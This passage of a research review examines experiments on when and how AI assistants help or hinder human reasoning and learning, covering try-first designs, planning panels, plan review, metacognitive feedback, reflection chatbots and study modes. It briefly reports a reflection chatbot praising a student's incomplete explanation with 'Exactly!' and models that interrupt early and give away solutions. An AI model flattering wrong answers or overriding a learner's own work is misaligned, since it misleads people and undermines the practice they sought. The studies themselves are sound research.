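Order also matters when people want to learn a method they can use later. In *Math Education with Large Language Models* (2023), Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues had about 1,200 people practise two SAT-style mathematics problems. Half had to try each problem before seeing the answer, and half saw the answer first. Within each half, some people saw only the correct answer, while others also saw an explanation from either ordinary GPT-4 or a version told to act as a tutor. After a one-minute break, everyone tried two similar problems without help.

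People who tried the problem before seeing an explanation were more than 10% more accurate on the test than those who saw the explanation first, according to EdTech Evolved's *Research Roundup*, a summary on an education company's website. Those who saw the explanation first still did better than people who saw only an answer.

Trying first also helped people who never saw an explanation. They may have benefited from the practice itself, or from finding out which step they couldn't do. Avoiding the AI's influence can't be the reason, because they saw at most a correct answer from it.

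In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues included explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People who saw these learned less than people who saw correct explanations but more than people who saw only the right answer. An explanation can apparently teach a useful method even when its arithmetic is wrong.

The experiment tested people about a minute after they had practised, so it can't show whether the benefit lasts. The Decoder's *From AI to A+* points out that the experiment also had no group that received ordinary textbook explanations. Those might have worked just as well if people tried the problem first.

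### Writing down ideas before asking for more

In *Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 60 people came up with arguments for a health claim, such as that urine can make a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, while the others had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

People who started alone produced 5.6 ideas on average, compared with 3.9 for those who started with GPT-4, but this difference just missed statistical significance (p = 0.063). Their ideas shared fewer words with GPT-4's suggestions (d = 0.75), and they felt more ownership of the result (5.0 out of 7, compared with 4.0). The variety of each person's ideas did not differ significantly between the groups.

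Some of the difference in overlap follows from the design, because everyone in the second group wrote at least three ideas before seeing any suggestions they could borrow from. Qin and colleagues also did not judge the quality of the ideas, and they told participants not to worry about whether the ideas were true. The experiment therefore shows that starting alone preserves people's own contributions, but not that those contributions are better.

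One participant who had GPT-4 from the start said, "The AI did all the writing." Another said that its speed made their own effort feel pointless. These comments suggest a loss of motivation, which could reduce the number of ideas even if GPT-4's suggestions did not influence what people thought.

### Why did starting with the assistant hold people back?

In the council task, people with 30 minutes may have written worse essays because the assistant's first replies anchored them, because chatting took time away from reading, or because they never properly took in the documents. The experiment gives some evidence on each explanation.

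Lost reading time is the least convincing explanation. The early and late groups both had 10 minutes with the assistant and 20 without it, yet the late group scored about 1.3 points higher. People who had the assistant throughout could have chatted for three times as long as the early group, but their essays were about as good as that group's. Unlike in Melumad and Yun's experiments, participants had to stay until time ran out, so stopping sooner can't explain the difference.

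The memory results fit the idea that people failed to take in the documents. With 30 minutes, people with constant access recalled about two of the seven documents, while those without the assistant recalled three. But recall doesn't fully explain essay quality, because with 10 minutes every group recalled about two documents and their essays still differed. Scores on true-or-false questions about the documents did not vary with the timing of access, but they averaged only 50% to 59%, so the test may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

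Anchoring certainly occurs in simpler tasks. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw a number either before or after some background information, then estimated a quantity. The researchers measured anchoring with this index:

index = |estimate − anchor| ÷ |true value − anchor|

An index of 0 means the person repeated the anchor, and 1 means their estimate equalled the true value. The average was 0.51 when people saw the anchor before the background and 0.68 when they saw it afterwards, so the anchor had a stronger effect when it came first. The paper reports an effect size of d = 0.52, although its averages and standard deviations imply about 0.8. The anchors were plain numbers, and people may treat an assistant's summary differently.

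The doctors' results suggest that anchoring on an AI's answer is not always harmful. Each of their cases was a single written description, which left less to skip than a set of seven documents, and the AI's answers were usually good. The council members needed a range of arguments that no single reply was likely to contain. If an early summary leaves something out, a person can find it only by reading further.

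Anchoring and unread material therefore probably worked together in the council task. To separate them, researchers could have everyone read all the documents, then show some people the assistant's view before they formed their own and others after. If the order still mattered, unread documents could not be the cause.

### Ten minutes or an afternoon

Someone with ten minutes and seven unfamiliar documents should probably ask the assistant straight away rather than save it for the end. It can summarise the documents and list the best arguments on each side, which leaves a few minutes to open the source that matters most. The person should expect to remember little afterwards, since nobody in the rushed groups remembered much.

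Someone with an afternoon to spend has good reason to read and write a draft first, then ask the assistant for arguments the draft has missed. In the council task, this made the essays more balanced, though they scored no higher than those of people working alone. It is better to get the assistant's opinion before showing it the draft, because the AI in the doctors' trial tended to repeat what the doctors had told it.

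This advice assumes the aim is to reason well about the material. The evidence gives no reason to delay asking for a doctor who needs the right diagnosis now and has an AI that is usually more accurate. A student who wants to pass an exam without help has a stronger reason to try first, even if they have only ten minutes.

The time needed depends on the material. Thirty minutes was generous for seven short documents that people normally got through in 20. The city employee's ten documents might take two full days to read, so an afternoon would be closer to the rushed condition. With a whole week, the employee has time to write a draft before using the assistant.

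## Does making people plan and question first improve AI-assisted work?

People can choose to read and draft before they open an assistant, but someone with a deadline may not. Designers can instead build a pause for thought into the tool. For example, the city employee might have to name the memo's readers before the assistant drafts it, or name an assumption behind the assistant's plan before accepting the result.

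Making people plan and question first is a cognitive forcing function. The idea comes from fields like medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and rules such as naming a second possible diagnosis before accepting the first. AI tools can apply it by delaying a recommendation or asking users to justify their decision.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), an influential early test, found that forcing functions reduced over-reliance compared with simply showing people the AI's explanations (recounted in Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026). But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. Those who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more than others, who may need the help more.

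That experiment came out before ChatGPT, and participants judged single recommendations. Someone who asks a current assistant for a memo may get a six-step plan and several pages of text, which are much harder to check. Newer experiments have therefore tried making people think before the assistant writes anything, while they review its plan, or between requests.

### Goals and steps before a draft

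*Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) tested the earliest of these points. In the study, 297 people in the United States each wrote two short professional briefs with GPT-5.3, an OpenAI model from 2026. One brief advised a city on whether to give its employees a four-day week, and the other advised a company on introducing hybrid work. The order varied, and the researchers offered £20 for each brief that ranked in the top five.

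For the first brief, 144 people had an ordinary chat window beside an editable document. The other 153 had the same tools plus two panels, which appeared after they typed their first request and before the assistant wrote a draft. The first panel had questions about goals, such as the main message, the intended reader and what that reader should do. The second had suggestions for breaking the task down, including methods of analysis, a structure and issues to consider.

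If the city employee typed "write a memo about charging drivers", the first panel might include a question about whether the memo is for the council or for shopkeepers. The second might include suggestions to compare the two traffic studies or estimate the effect on small shops. The assistant generated these options from each person's request and earlier choices, so the panels act as an adaptive scaffold. The result resembles an action plan that the user has helped to choose.

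For the second brief, nobody had the panels. Three days later, the researchers asked everyone what they had written about.

| | Panels for the first brief | Ordinary chat for both |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 min | 16.4 min |
| Time on second brief | 10.8 min | 10.6 min |
| Workload, first brief (1–10) | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Workload, second brief (1–10) | 4.1 | 3.9 |
| Named the first topic three days later | 65% | 46% |
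| Named the second topic three days later | 54% | 38% |

People who had the panels wrote better first briefs (g = 0.29) and, by a slightly smaller margin, better second briefs (g = 0.21). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the panel group did better than about 61% of the other group on the first brief and 58% on the second.

The panels added more than 11 minutes to the first brief but almost no time to the second. Extra time alone probably doesn't explain the better briefs, because people who spent longer did not write noticeably better ones once the researchers accounted for the panels. But people chose how long to spend, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group required to spend 28 minutes without panels.

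The groups also differed by chance at the start. About 36% of the ordinary-chat group had a postgraduate or professional degree, compared with 23% of the panel group, and more of the ordinary-chat group used AI every day. These differences would more likely hide a benefit of the panels than create one.

### How much better were the briefs?

An AI judge, GPT-5.4, scored all 594 briefs from 1 to 4 on seven qualities, such as the strength of the argument and the credibility of the evidence. The panel group's average was only 0.09 points higher for the first brief and 0.07 for the second. The g values look larger because most briefs got similar scores.

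People also rated a random fifth of the briefs, and their ratings showed a much larger difference, about 0.44 points for the first brief and 0.43 for the second. They saw the briefs as the writers had laid them out. The AI judge received plain text because layout had influenced its scores in a first round, and briefs written with the panels had more headings.

The human raters may have rewarded tidy formatting too. But the largest difference in their scores, at least a full point in both tasks, was for how feasible the recommendations were, and headings alone seem unlikely to produce that. The AI judge used a narrower range of scores than the people did, which would also shrink its estimate of the benefit. The human and AI scores agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.66. The panels therefore probably helped, but the size of the benefit depends on whether people or the AI judged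 the work.

Kewenig and colleagues did not preregister the study, meaning they did not publicly commit to an analysis plan before collecting data. Removing the formatting before scoring was sensible, but it was one of several choices that could have affected the results. Such choices matter most for the second brief, where the evidence of a benefit was borderline (p = 0.037).

The panels may have had a lasting effect by teaching people to write better requests. On the second brief, the researchers scored everyone's messages to the assistant for clear goals and for breaking the task into parts. The panel group averaged 14.4 out of 39 and the other group 11.1.

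These averages are low partly because 40% of all participants pasted in a large part of the task description, which earned a score of zero. The share was 37% in the panel group and 44% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the rest, the average was about 22.8 in the panel group and 19.7 in the other. So roughly half of the gap came from less pasting and half from better requests among people who wrote their own.

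Both groups still had GPT-5.3 for the second brief, so the experiment tested whether people got better at working with an assistant, not whether they could analyse a problem without one. Kewenig and colleagues cite another experiment in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting an LLM did no better at first, but improved the most on a later task without it.

### What people remembered and how it felt

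Only 159 people, about half of those invited, answered the questions three days later. Similar shares of both groups replied, which is reassuring, but the people who replied may still have differed from those who did not. The estimates are also very imprecise. For the first brief, the plausible range for the odds ratio is 1.2 to 21.

The memory test was also very easy. People only had to name each brief's topic, and an answer counted even if it named the other brief's topic. Someone who wrote "the four-day week" would score the same whether they remembered every argument or none. Still, more than half of the ordinary-chat group failed this test for the first brief, which suggests that many had paid little attention to their own work.

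On the first brief, people using the panels found it more demanding to write requests and keep track of their ideas, and they felt more rushed and frustrated. They rated the AI about a third of a point less helpful on a five-point scale and felt slightly less in control, even though they had more ways to steer it. Some said they needed more time to learn how to use the panels, or that choosing between goals took expertise they did not have.

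A person using such a tool would notice the extra 11 minutes but would not see the weaker brief they might have written without it. The English pupils and Michigan students in the note-taking experiments similarly failed to see what they were missing when they preferred the aids they learned less from.

### Questioning the assistant's plan

Some assistants show users a plan before or alongside a draft. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether questions about the plan help people notice its mistakes. They had 214 people review five plans and drafts that GPT-4o wrote for tasks such as analysing product reviews and tidying up meeting minutes. Three plans contained an error: a wrong step, a missing step or several irrelevant ones. The drafts followed the plans, including their errors.

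Everyone first judged whether the work was ready to use. Then they met one of four versions of the next step:

- **Assumptions.** People chose a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed. They could pick from a list or write their own answer.
- **What if.** People chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both.** People answered the question about assumptions and then the one about what might happen.
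- **No question.** People just clicked to continue.

Finally, everyone judged the work again and wrote feedback for the AI, which the researchers used to measure over-reliance.

People asked to look for assumptions over-relied on the AI least, and those asked to consider what might happen over-relied most. These two groups differed statistically significantly from each other, but neither did from the group asked no question. This is evidence that asking about assumptions works better than asking what might happen, but only weak evidence that either works better than asking nothing.

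A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the reverse of the main result. It estimated accuracy at 33% for people who looked for assumptions, 52% for those who were asked no question and 58% for those who considered what might happen. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless describe the two analyses as consistent.

A coding mistake might explain the contradiction. In the main results, people were less accurate on tasks with errors, but in the second analysis they were more accurate on those tasks. Both reversals would make sense if the statistical model had predicted wrong answers instead of right ones, in which case it would support the assumptions question after all. But this is only a guess, and the experiment shouldn't carry much weight until the researchers clear it up.

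The two questions called for different kinds of thinking, but they also differed in how they were written. GPT-4o listed possible assumptions for each step, including one false option, while the what-if questions followed a fixed template. People who looked for assumptions may therefore have done better because the list gave them specific ideas, as Kämmer and colleagues' checklist did when it included the right diagnosis.

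In separate interviews, 12 people tried both questions and the version without questions. One had skimmed a draft and did not know where to start checking it. Prompted by the question about assumptions, this person went back to a particular step, where the AI had apparently assumed it had information that was not in the documents. Similarly, the city employee might find that a plan to "compare the two estimates" assumes that both studies counted the same vehicles.

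Asking more questions didn't clearly help. In the main experiment, people who answered both types of question found the process more helpful than those who answered only one, but they did not catch significantly more errors. They also found it more mentally demanding than people who only looked for assumptions. Similarly, doctors liked the SLOW checklist, but it did not improve their judgment.

### Letting people edit the plan

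Users could also correct a bad plan themselves. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people supervised an AI agent, a system that can take actions as well as answer questions, through six simulated everyday tasks. The agent, which ran on the old GPT-3.5-turbo model, wrote a plan for each task, then carried it out one step at a time.

Some people could edit the plans, some could correct the agent while it worked, some could do both, and some could do neither. The researchers rated each plan out of 5 and asked people whether they trusted it to produce the right result.

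| Task | Original plan | After people edited it | Trusted the plan (people who could not edit it) | Right result without human help | Right result when people could edit and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanging currency | 2.0 | 2.3 | 84% | 0% | 13% |
| Paying a credit card bill | 3.0 | 2.9 | 84% | 78% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | 3.0 | 2.8 | 94% | 44% | 52% |
| Setting alarms | 5.0 | 4.5 | 95% | 95% | 82% |
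| Booking flights | 5.0 | 4.7 | 86% | 98% | 90% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 81% | 6% | 22% |

People who could not edit the plans trusted the three flawed ones about as often as the three good ones. Some of this trust was reasonable, since the flawed plan for the credit card still led to the right result 78% of the time. The plan for the trip was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. A person may therefore need to check both the plan and the result.

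Editing helped with the currency task, where the plan combined two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. People could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. When the plan was already good, people's edits made it worse on average. They may have felt they should change something because they had the option to edit.

Correcting the agent as it worked helped with the trip, where people could see that it had picked the wrong itinerary. But across all six tasks, people who could both edit the plan and correct the agent got the right result 56% of the time, compared with 54% when the agent worked alone. They also found the work more demanding.

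A better model would make fewer errors for people to fix and produce more good plans that their changes could make worse. The results suggest that people need a reason to suspect a particular step and enough knowledge to correct it, as well as a chance to intervene.

Kewenig and colleagues' panels may have had clearer benefits because people used them to specify things only they could decide, such as the reader and purpose of a brief. Reviewing a finished plan requires people to find mistakes the AI missed, which is usually harder. But the two experiments used different tasks and models, so this explanation is untested.

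### Assistants that ask instead of answer

An assistant can also draw out a person's thinking by asking questions. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment by Xu and colleagues in which some people answered an AI's questions and others reviewed its finished output. Those who answered questions spent more time developing and revising their ideas but felt more confident in the process. They also thought more about the underlying problem and came up with more practical solutions than people who had no AI.

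*Designing Against Deskilling* cites a similar result from a creative task. An LLM that drew out people's own ideas by asking questions preserved the quality of the ideas and people's sense of ownership, but required more effort.

Ghosh and colleagues cite research by Kazemitabaar and colleagues that compared several ways of keeping learners involved when an AI writes code. The most effective method had learners reason through the program's structure step by step before they saw the full code.

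In each case, the person produces something before receiving the AI's version. An assistant might ask the city employee, "Which of the two traffic estimates do you trust more, and why?" Answering both parts requires comparing the studies, but the employee can also just type "the second one" and move on.

### Feedback on one's own requests

People who want to keep a skill also have to notice how much of the work they are handing over to AI. *Designing Against Deskilling* reports a preregistered experiment on this problem. In it, 704 people in the UK practised ten fraction problems and then took a six-question test, knowing in advance that they would have no AI help on the test.

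The assistant ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It explained only how to approach the problem unless someone explicitly asked for the full answer. After each problem, some people also got short, three-part feedback on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to pay attention to next. The feedback never included advice to ask for less help.

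Other people could earn more points, which had no cash value, by relying less on the assistant. A correct answer earned 10 points if they had asked for no help or only guidance, 5 if they had asked for part of the calculation, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer.

| Group | People | Share of problems where they asked for the full answer | Practice score | Test score without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
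| No AI | 146 | – | 68% | 65% |
| AI only | 137 | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 144 | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points reward | 138 | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 139 | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Feedback reduced requests for full answers (odds ratio 0.47) and raised people's scores on the unaided test (odds ratio 1.51). The reward did not significantly affect either.

The odds ratio of 0.47 makes the effect of feedback on requests seem larger than it was. With the groups combined, people asked for the full answer on about 11.5% of problems with feedback and 16.5% without it, a fall of less than a third. The odds ratio estimates the effect on a given person, whereas these averages include the many people who never asked for an answer. Feedback raised test scores by about 5 or 6 percentage points.

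The evidence is also less firm than the term "statistically significant" implies. The researchers used one-sided tests, which gave p-values of 0.026 and 0.030. Two-sided tests would give about 0.05 and 0.06. One-sided tests are legitimate when planned in advance, as these were, but the study needs repeating.

Feedback brought people's scores back to about the level of the group that had no AI, but not clearly above it. The hints-only tutor in the Turkish school had the same effect. Both designs may stop an assistant from interfering with practice, but someone who only wanted to do well on an unaided test would have learned about as much by practising alone.

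In this experiment, though, there was little harm to undo, as the AI-only group scored just 3 points lower on the test than the group without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant explained the method by default, which may have prevented some of the damage seen in earlier fraction experiments. Fewer than 40% of the AI-only group ever asked for a full answer, whereas most people who had GPT-5 in Liu, Christian and colleagues' second experiment said they had mainly used it for answers.

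### Why did feedback work better than points?

About 38% of people who got feedback alone requested at least one full answer, almost the same as in the AI-only group. But repeat requests were less common with feedback. After asking for one answer, people asked for the next one too 56% of the time, compared with 70% without feedback. The feedback seems to have interrupted the habit of asking for answers as it was forming.

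The reward made people use the assistant less overall. People who had only the reward asked for help on 23% fewer problems than the AI-only group, but when they did ask, they still requested the full answer 63% of the time. They had no reason to avoid asking for guidance, since it didn't lose them points. Some people may have taken the scheme as a general warning against using AI and so missed useful explanations. A reward of real money might have had a different effect.

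The messages, which the researchers call metacognitive feedback, changed what people did but did not make them measurably better at predicting their scores or telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The feedback may have worked more like a timely reminder than a lesson in self-assessment.

The test came right after practice, so the experiment can't show whether the gain lasts. It also can't show which of the three parts of the feedback mattered. But the approach has a practical advantage over a tutor that doesn't give answers, because anyone who needs an answer can still get it. The city employee might see a note like "I've explained why the sources disagree in the last four documents. Do you want to try the next one yourself?"

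### Will people put up with it?

These steps can only help people who go through them, and students were finding ways around such steps long before ChatGPT. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) cites 2004 research in which 72% of students' requests for help from tutoring software were unproductive attempts to exploit the system.

Kobler and colleagues analysed 500 conversations (12,650 messages) between university students and AI tools. Most of the tools were optional and coached students with questions and hints. One biochemistry tutor kept asking questions but gave the answer if students pressed for it. A stricter one, used later in the same course, offered only guiding questions until students showed they understood. In a computer science course, students could use an unrestricted assistant for all their work.

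Educators designed the coaching tools for sustained discussion, but the researchers found that students mainly wanted answers. Students used the optional tools mostly around deadlines, and 59% of a semester's interactions took place in a single exam week. When an assistant was part of the course, students often pasted in assignment questions word for word.

Conversations with the stricter biochemistry tutor averaged 14.5 messages, compared with 9 for the more flexible one. Students may have thought harder, or they may have sent more messages trying to get an answer. The two tutors also covered different topics at different times in the semester.

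Kobler and colleagues argue that how a course uses a tool is more strongly linked to students' behaviour than the tool's design is. The comparison can't fully separate the two, because the assistant built into a course was also the unrestricted one. Students in that course may have pasted in questions because the assistant would answer them, not because it was part of the course.

The study also measured behaviour, not learning. An LLM scored the messages for behaviours such as asking for answers or rejecting hints, and its scores matched human judgments fairly well (correlations of 0.59 to 0.72). But a student who asks for one answer the night before an exam might already understand the rest. The results show that students often don't follow the process a designer intended, but not how much less they learn as a result.

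Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether such a tool works. In a separate set of conversations where students rated each reply, Kobler and colleagues found no link between the ratings and behaviour that suggested learning. A company that removes every step its users dislike could therefore remove steps that help them. The ratings of Kewenig and colleagues' panels also suggest this.

### Study modes and other defaults

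ChatGPT's Study Mode, Gemini's Guided Learning and Claude's Learning Mode are coaching modes that emphasise guiding questions and support for the learner's own reasoning. They follow the same principle as the Turkish school's tutor, but researchers assigned whole classes to that tutor. People have to choose to use a study mode, and they can switch back to the ordinary assistant when a deadline gets close.

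*Designing Against Deskilling* cites evidence that some students get around restrictions on what an assistant provides when an unrestricted one is available. It also cites evidence that refusing to give answers can discourage weaker students and make them more dependent on the system. A student who can't start a problem may learn nothing from questions about it, while a worked example could help them start.

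A default that people can override may be a better compromise. In the fraction experiment, the assistant explained the method first and gave the full answer to anyone who asked, and most people never asked. They were in a study and knew a test was coming, so students busy with other assignments might behave differently. But the result suggests that many people will accept a small obstacle if they can skip it.

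How much friction is worthwhile depends on the work. An extra 11 minutes is little time to spend on a recommendation that will affect a whole city, but a lot for a routine email. In Kewenig and colleagues' second task, people who had used the panels once went on to write slightly better briefs without spending any longer, which suggests that the extra time may not be needed every time. That task came straight after the first, so the habit may not last.

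The city employee could get much of the same structure without a special tool. Before asking for a draft, they could write down who will read the memo, what the council has to decide and which conflicts between the documents need explaining. When the assistant proposes a plan, they could ask what assumptions the most important step depends on. But without an interface that requires these steps, they would have to remember them when they were busy.

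## Does the structure need an AI, or would fixed prompts do?

To remember these steps, the city employee could keep a printed list of questions next to the keyboard. What does each traffic study count? What would have to be true for the shopkeepers to be right? What would an opponent of the charge say about this memo? Such a list costs almost nothing and, if structure is what helps, might provide most of the benefit of a specially designed assistant.

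But a list can't respond to a weak answer, such as "shopkeepers always complain". An adaptive scaffold could ask how the employee knows that, and ask again after a vague reply. It could also give less help as the employee improves.

The same flexibility creates risks. When an assistant finds a gap in an employee's argument, it can also fill that gap, which leaves the employee with less to work out. It also chooses which point to raise next, so it may steer people without recommending anything.

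### The same questions on a page and in a chat

*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI chatbot with fixed written questions. In the experiment, 1,173 people in the United States discussed a disputed policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, by text in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked questions and gave no opinions. Others spent the time answering written questions on the same themes: what they thought, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how someone who disagreed might reason. The rest watched an unrelated video.

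Groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions than groups that had answered the written questions (d = 0.27) or watched the video (d = 0.31). If scores follow a bell curve, the average chatbot group did better than about 61% of the groups with written questions. The written questions had no detectable benefit over the video. The chatbot's advantage came mostly from groups whose members initially disagreed about the policy.

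An AI judge scored the messages on qualities such as how well they justified a position and how they treated counterarguments. It ran on Gemma 4 31B, the same Google model as the chatbot, so it may have favoured people who had picked up the chatbot's way of arguing. Li and colleagues checked its scores against another Google model and against human judgments of 108 messages. The scores agreed well, which makes a large bias less likely. However, they don't measure whether people reached sounder conclusions.

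Afterwards, people who answered the written questions rated their understanding of the policy lower than people who watched the video did. That may be a good sign, since the questions could have exposed gaps in their knowledge. But they also took slightly more extreme positions (d = 0.14), perhaps because people who reason alone tend to collect arguments for their own side. Both findings come from exploratory tests and need repeating.

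A written form did better in a study of university students. In *Supporting Self-Reflection at Scale with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues (2024) gave 112 programming students one of three ways to review an assignment. Some filled in a form with three open questions about how the new ideas related to what they already knew, what followed from those ideas and what had been difficult. Others discussed the same topics with a GPT-3.5 Turbo chatbot, and the rest reread key lecture slides.

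In an exam two weeks later, the form group averaged 68.3%, the chatbot group 66.9% and the slides group 62.3%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Judging by the published test statistics, the chatbot's effect compared with the form could plausibly be anywhere from lowering scores by 11 points to raising them by 8. An advantage as large as the one Li and colleagues found would be about 5 points here, so the experiment could easily have missed it. The participants were also unusual, because only about one in ten students on the course opened the optional link. Schimpf and colleagues' goal-setting trial also found no significant difference between an AI coach and written questions.

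In Kumar and colleagues' other experiment, with 145 students on a database course, one student liked the chatbot's follow-up questions because "otherwise sometimes I wouldn't know what to say or ask". But the chatbot also praised answers freely. When a student explained two-phase locking, a rule for coordinating access to a database, as "there is a lock before reading and writing", it replied "Exactly!", although the explanation leaves out the two phases. A fixed form would neither have corrected the explanation nor approved it. Students became more confident after talking to the chatbot, but they did not do significantly better in the exam than students who had done no reflection.

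### Two weeks of critical reading

Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested AI feedback over a longer period in *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading*. They had 46 students read six short research papers in two weeks. For at least three sections of each paper, the students answered a critical-thinking question, such as what the findings might mean for future technology, and then revised their answers.

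Before revising their answers, 15 students saw comments and an answer from an AI agent playing a researcher from another discipline. Another 15 saw comments and answers from three such agents. The remaining 16 saw a fixed reminder to improve their answers.

Before and after the two weeks, everyone read a paper and answered set questions about it. Four PhD students graded the answers on five aspects of critical thinking, such as the use of evidence, without knowing which test each came from. Scores rose substantially for students who worked with one agent (d = 1.18) or three (d = 1.28). Students with the fixed reminder improved significantly only at explaining the issue, not overall. The groups started at similar levels, and the difference in improvement between them was statistically significant.

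The final test had the same format as the first, which students took before using the agents. The gains therefore seem to reflect what students could do unaided, at least within a few days of the training. This is one of the more encouraging results for using AI to practise analysis.

With about 15 people per group, though, the measured effects are probably too large. The fixed reminder was also a weak comparison because it was general, whereas the agents criticised each answer and offered one of their own. A sheet with an expert's model answers, or a question like "How would a sociologist criticise this study?", would have been a harder test. The reminder group also used AI, since GPT-4 Turbo wrote questions to suit each section for all three groups. The experiment is good evidence for specific feedback, but it doesn't show how much of that feedback has to come from a live assistant.

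Adding more agents had no clear benefit. Students with three agents were more likely than those with one to say that their analytical skills had improved (8 of 15, compared with 2 of 15), but their test scores were not significantly better. Four students with three agents found the feedback nitpicking, including one who complained that it always took the form "Yes, but". Nobody with one agent complained of nitpicking, although the agents had the same instructions. Of the 16 students who had the fixed reminder, seven called it the least helpful feature and four called it the most helpful.

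### Checklists, challenges and more elaborate questions

An assistant can structure a person's work or question their reasoning. *Structuring versus Problematizing* (Güreş, Nazaretsky and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches in a study of 63 apprentice pharmacy technicians in Switzerland. In a simulation, a father asked for help with his six-month-old baby's diarrhoea. The apprentices questioned him and discussed possible causes with a simulated pharmacist that ran on GPT-4o.

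For 31 apprentices, the pharmacist mostly broke the work into steps and reported how much of a seven-item checklist they had covered. For the other 32, it mostly raised problems by asking questions such as "Which hypothesis do you commit to now, and why?" Everyone then handled new clients without the pharmacist.

Neither approach led to better results with the new clients. Both groups found unfamiliar cases hard, scoring about 39% for identifying and explaining the causes of a second baby's diarrhoea and 20% to 24% when the clients were a breastfeeding mother and her baby. The experiment was too small to detect a modest difference between the approaches.

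Apprentices introduced new ideas in 46% of their replies to the pharmacist that raised problems, compared with 22% of replies to the one that imposed order. Those with the more orderly pharmacist consulted it more often, about 6.2 times per session compared with 4.8. The overall share of correct replies was similar, at 75% and 77%. Prompting people to contribute more ideas had no measurable later benefit here, though it may still be worthwhile.

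Güreş and colleagues conclude that both approaches helped, but their study had no comparison group without AI. The orderly pharmacist's most distinctive job was keeping track of a checklist that Swiss vocational schools already teach, and simple software rules handled that. A printed copy with boxes to tick could do much of the same job. A challenge to someone's reasoning is harder to print because it depends on what that person has just said.

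However, more elaborate challenges are not necessarily better. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Writing*, tested a chatbot called MAIKE with 65 secondary-school pupils. The pupils wrote an essay on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then revised it with either MAIKE or a plain tutoring chatbot. MAIKE looked for weak arguments in the essay, selected a question about one of them, followed up on the pupil's replies, and then asked how the pupil would change the text. The plain tutor had only one set of instructions. Both used the same small model, Ministral 3 8B, and the researchers barred both from writing any of the essay.

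Excluding three pupils who barely attempted the task, 12 of the 30 pupils using MAIKE (40%) improved their essay, as did 13 of the 32 using the plain tutor (41%). The teachers' marks were a rough measure. They gave each aspect of an essay 0, 1 or 2 points, and Favero and colleagues dropped two of the five aspects because the teachers agreed on them no more often than they would by chance.

Pupils who used MAIKE spent more of the conversation on ideas (56% of messages, compared with 44%), although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Within the MAIKE group, pupils who more often made a substantial edit after discussing an idea improved more. This was one of 13 patterns the researchers examined, and it doesn't show that the edits resulted from the questioning.

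MAIKE typically took 18 seconds to reply, while the plain tutor took four. With about 16 replies per pupil, that adds nearly four minutes of waiting. Early users of a similar prototype, *Critical Inker* (2026), said its chatbot prompted some reflection but sometimes asked about points they thought they had already addressed. A printed list has the same fault, but skipping a line on a page is easier than getting a chatbot to move on.

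### How much help do assistants give away?

MAIKE had strict limits on what it could supply. Without such limits, AI models tend to help early and reveal a lot, as Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Assistants Overassist*. They had four models, including GPT-5.2, watch a smaller LLM act as a student and solve 1,500 problems in coding, mathematics and brain teasers. The student's working appeared 50 characters at a time, and the model watching could interrupt once, with any message.

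On average, the models interrupted 90% of the time, after seeing only 18% of the working. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98% of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Teo and colleagues also asked 25 people to help with a selection of the brain teasers:

| Helping with brain teasers | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupted the student | 74% | 94% |
| Average point of interruption | 74% of the way through | 24% of the way through |
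| Messages that revealed the full solution | 5% | 14% |
| Messages that came close to revealing it | 30% | 45% |

The models were more selective when they could see all the student's working and whether the final answer was right. In that case they interrupted 54% of the time, and almost never when the student had succeeded. So they often interrupted early because they couldn't tell whether the student would get the answer right. Telling them to step in only if it was truly necessary made little difference.

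About a quarter of the models' interruptions turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 5% did the reverse. The "student" was a program, and the help did not reliably improve its performance on related problems. This is weak evidence about human learning, because the program had the earlier help only as text to read before the next problem.

The experiment is better evidence about the helpers, but the people were online recruits, not experienced teachers, and most chat assistants respond only when asked. The finding about solutions is more relevant to everyday use. If the employee asks for a hint about why the traffic studies disagree, the assistant may give the whole explanation, which a printed question can't do.

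### Can a neutral conversation steer people?

An assistant may also influence people when it recommends nothing. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had 200 US adults write advice for people facing three real dilemmas. In one, someone had to choose between taking a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

For the second dilemma, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, each instructed to help them reason without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written passage about the dilemma. Nobody had AI for the first or third dilemma.

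After each dilemma, participants rated from 1 to 6 how much they resembled people with various values. Rahman and colleagues compared personal values, such as achievement and independence, with social values, such as tradition and concern for others:

personal focus = average rating for personal values − average rating for social values

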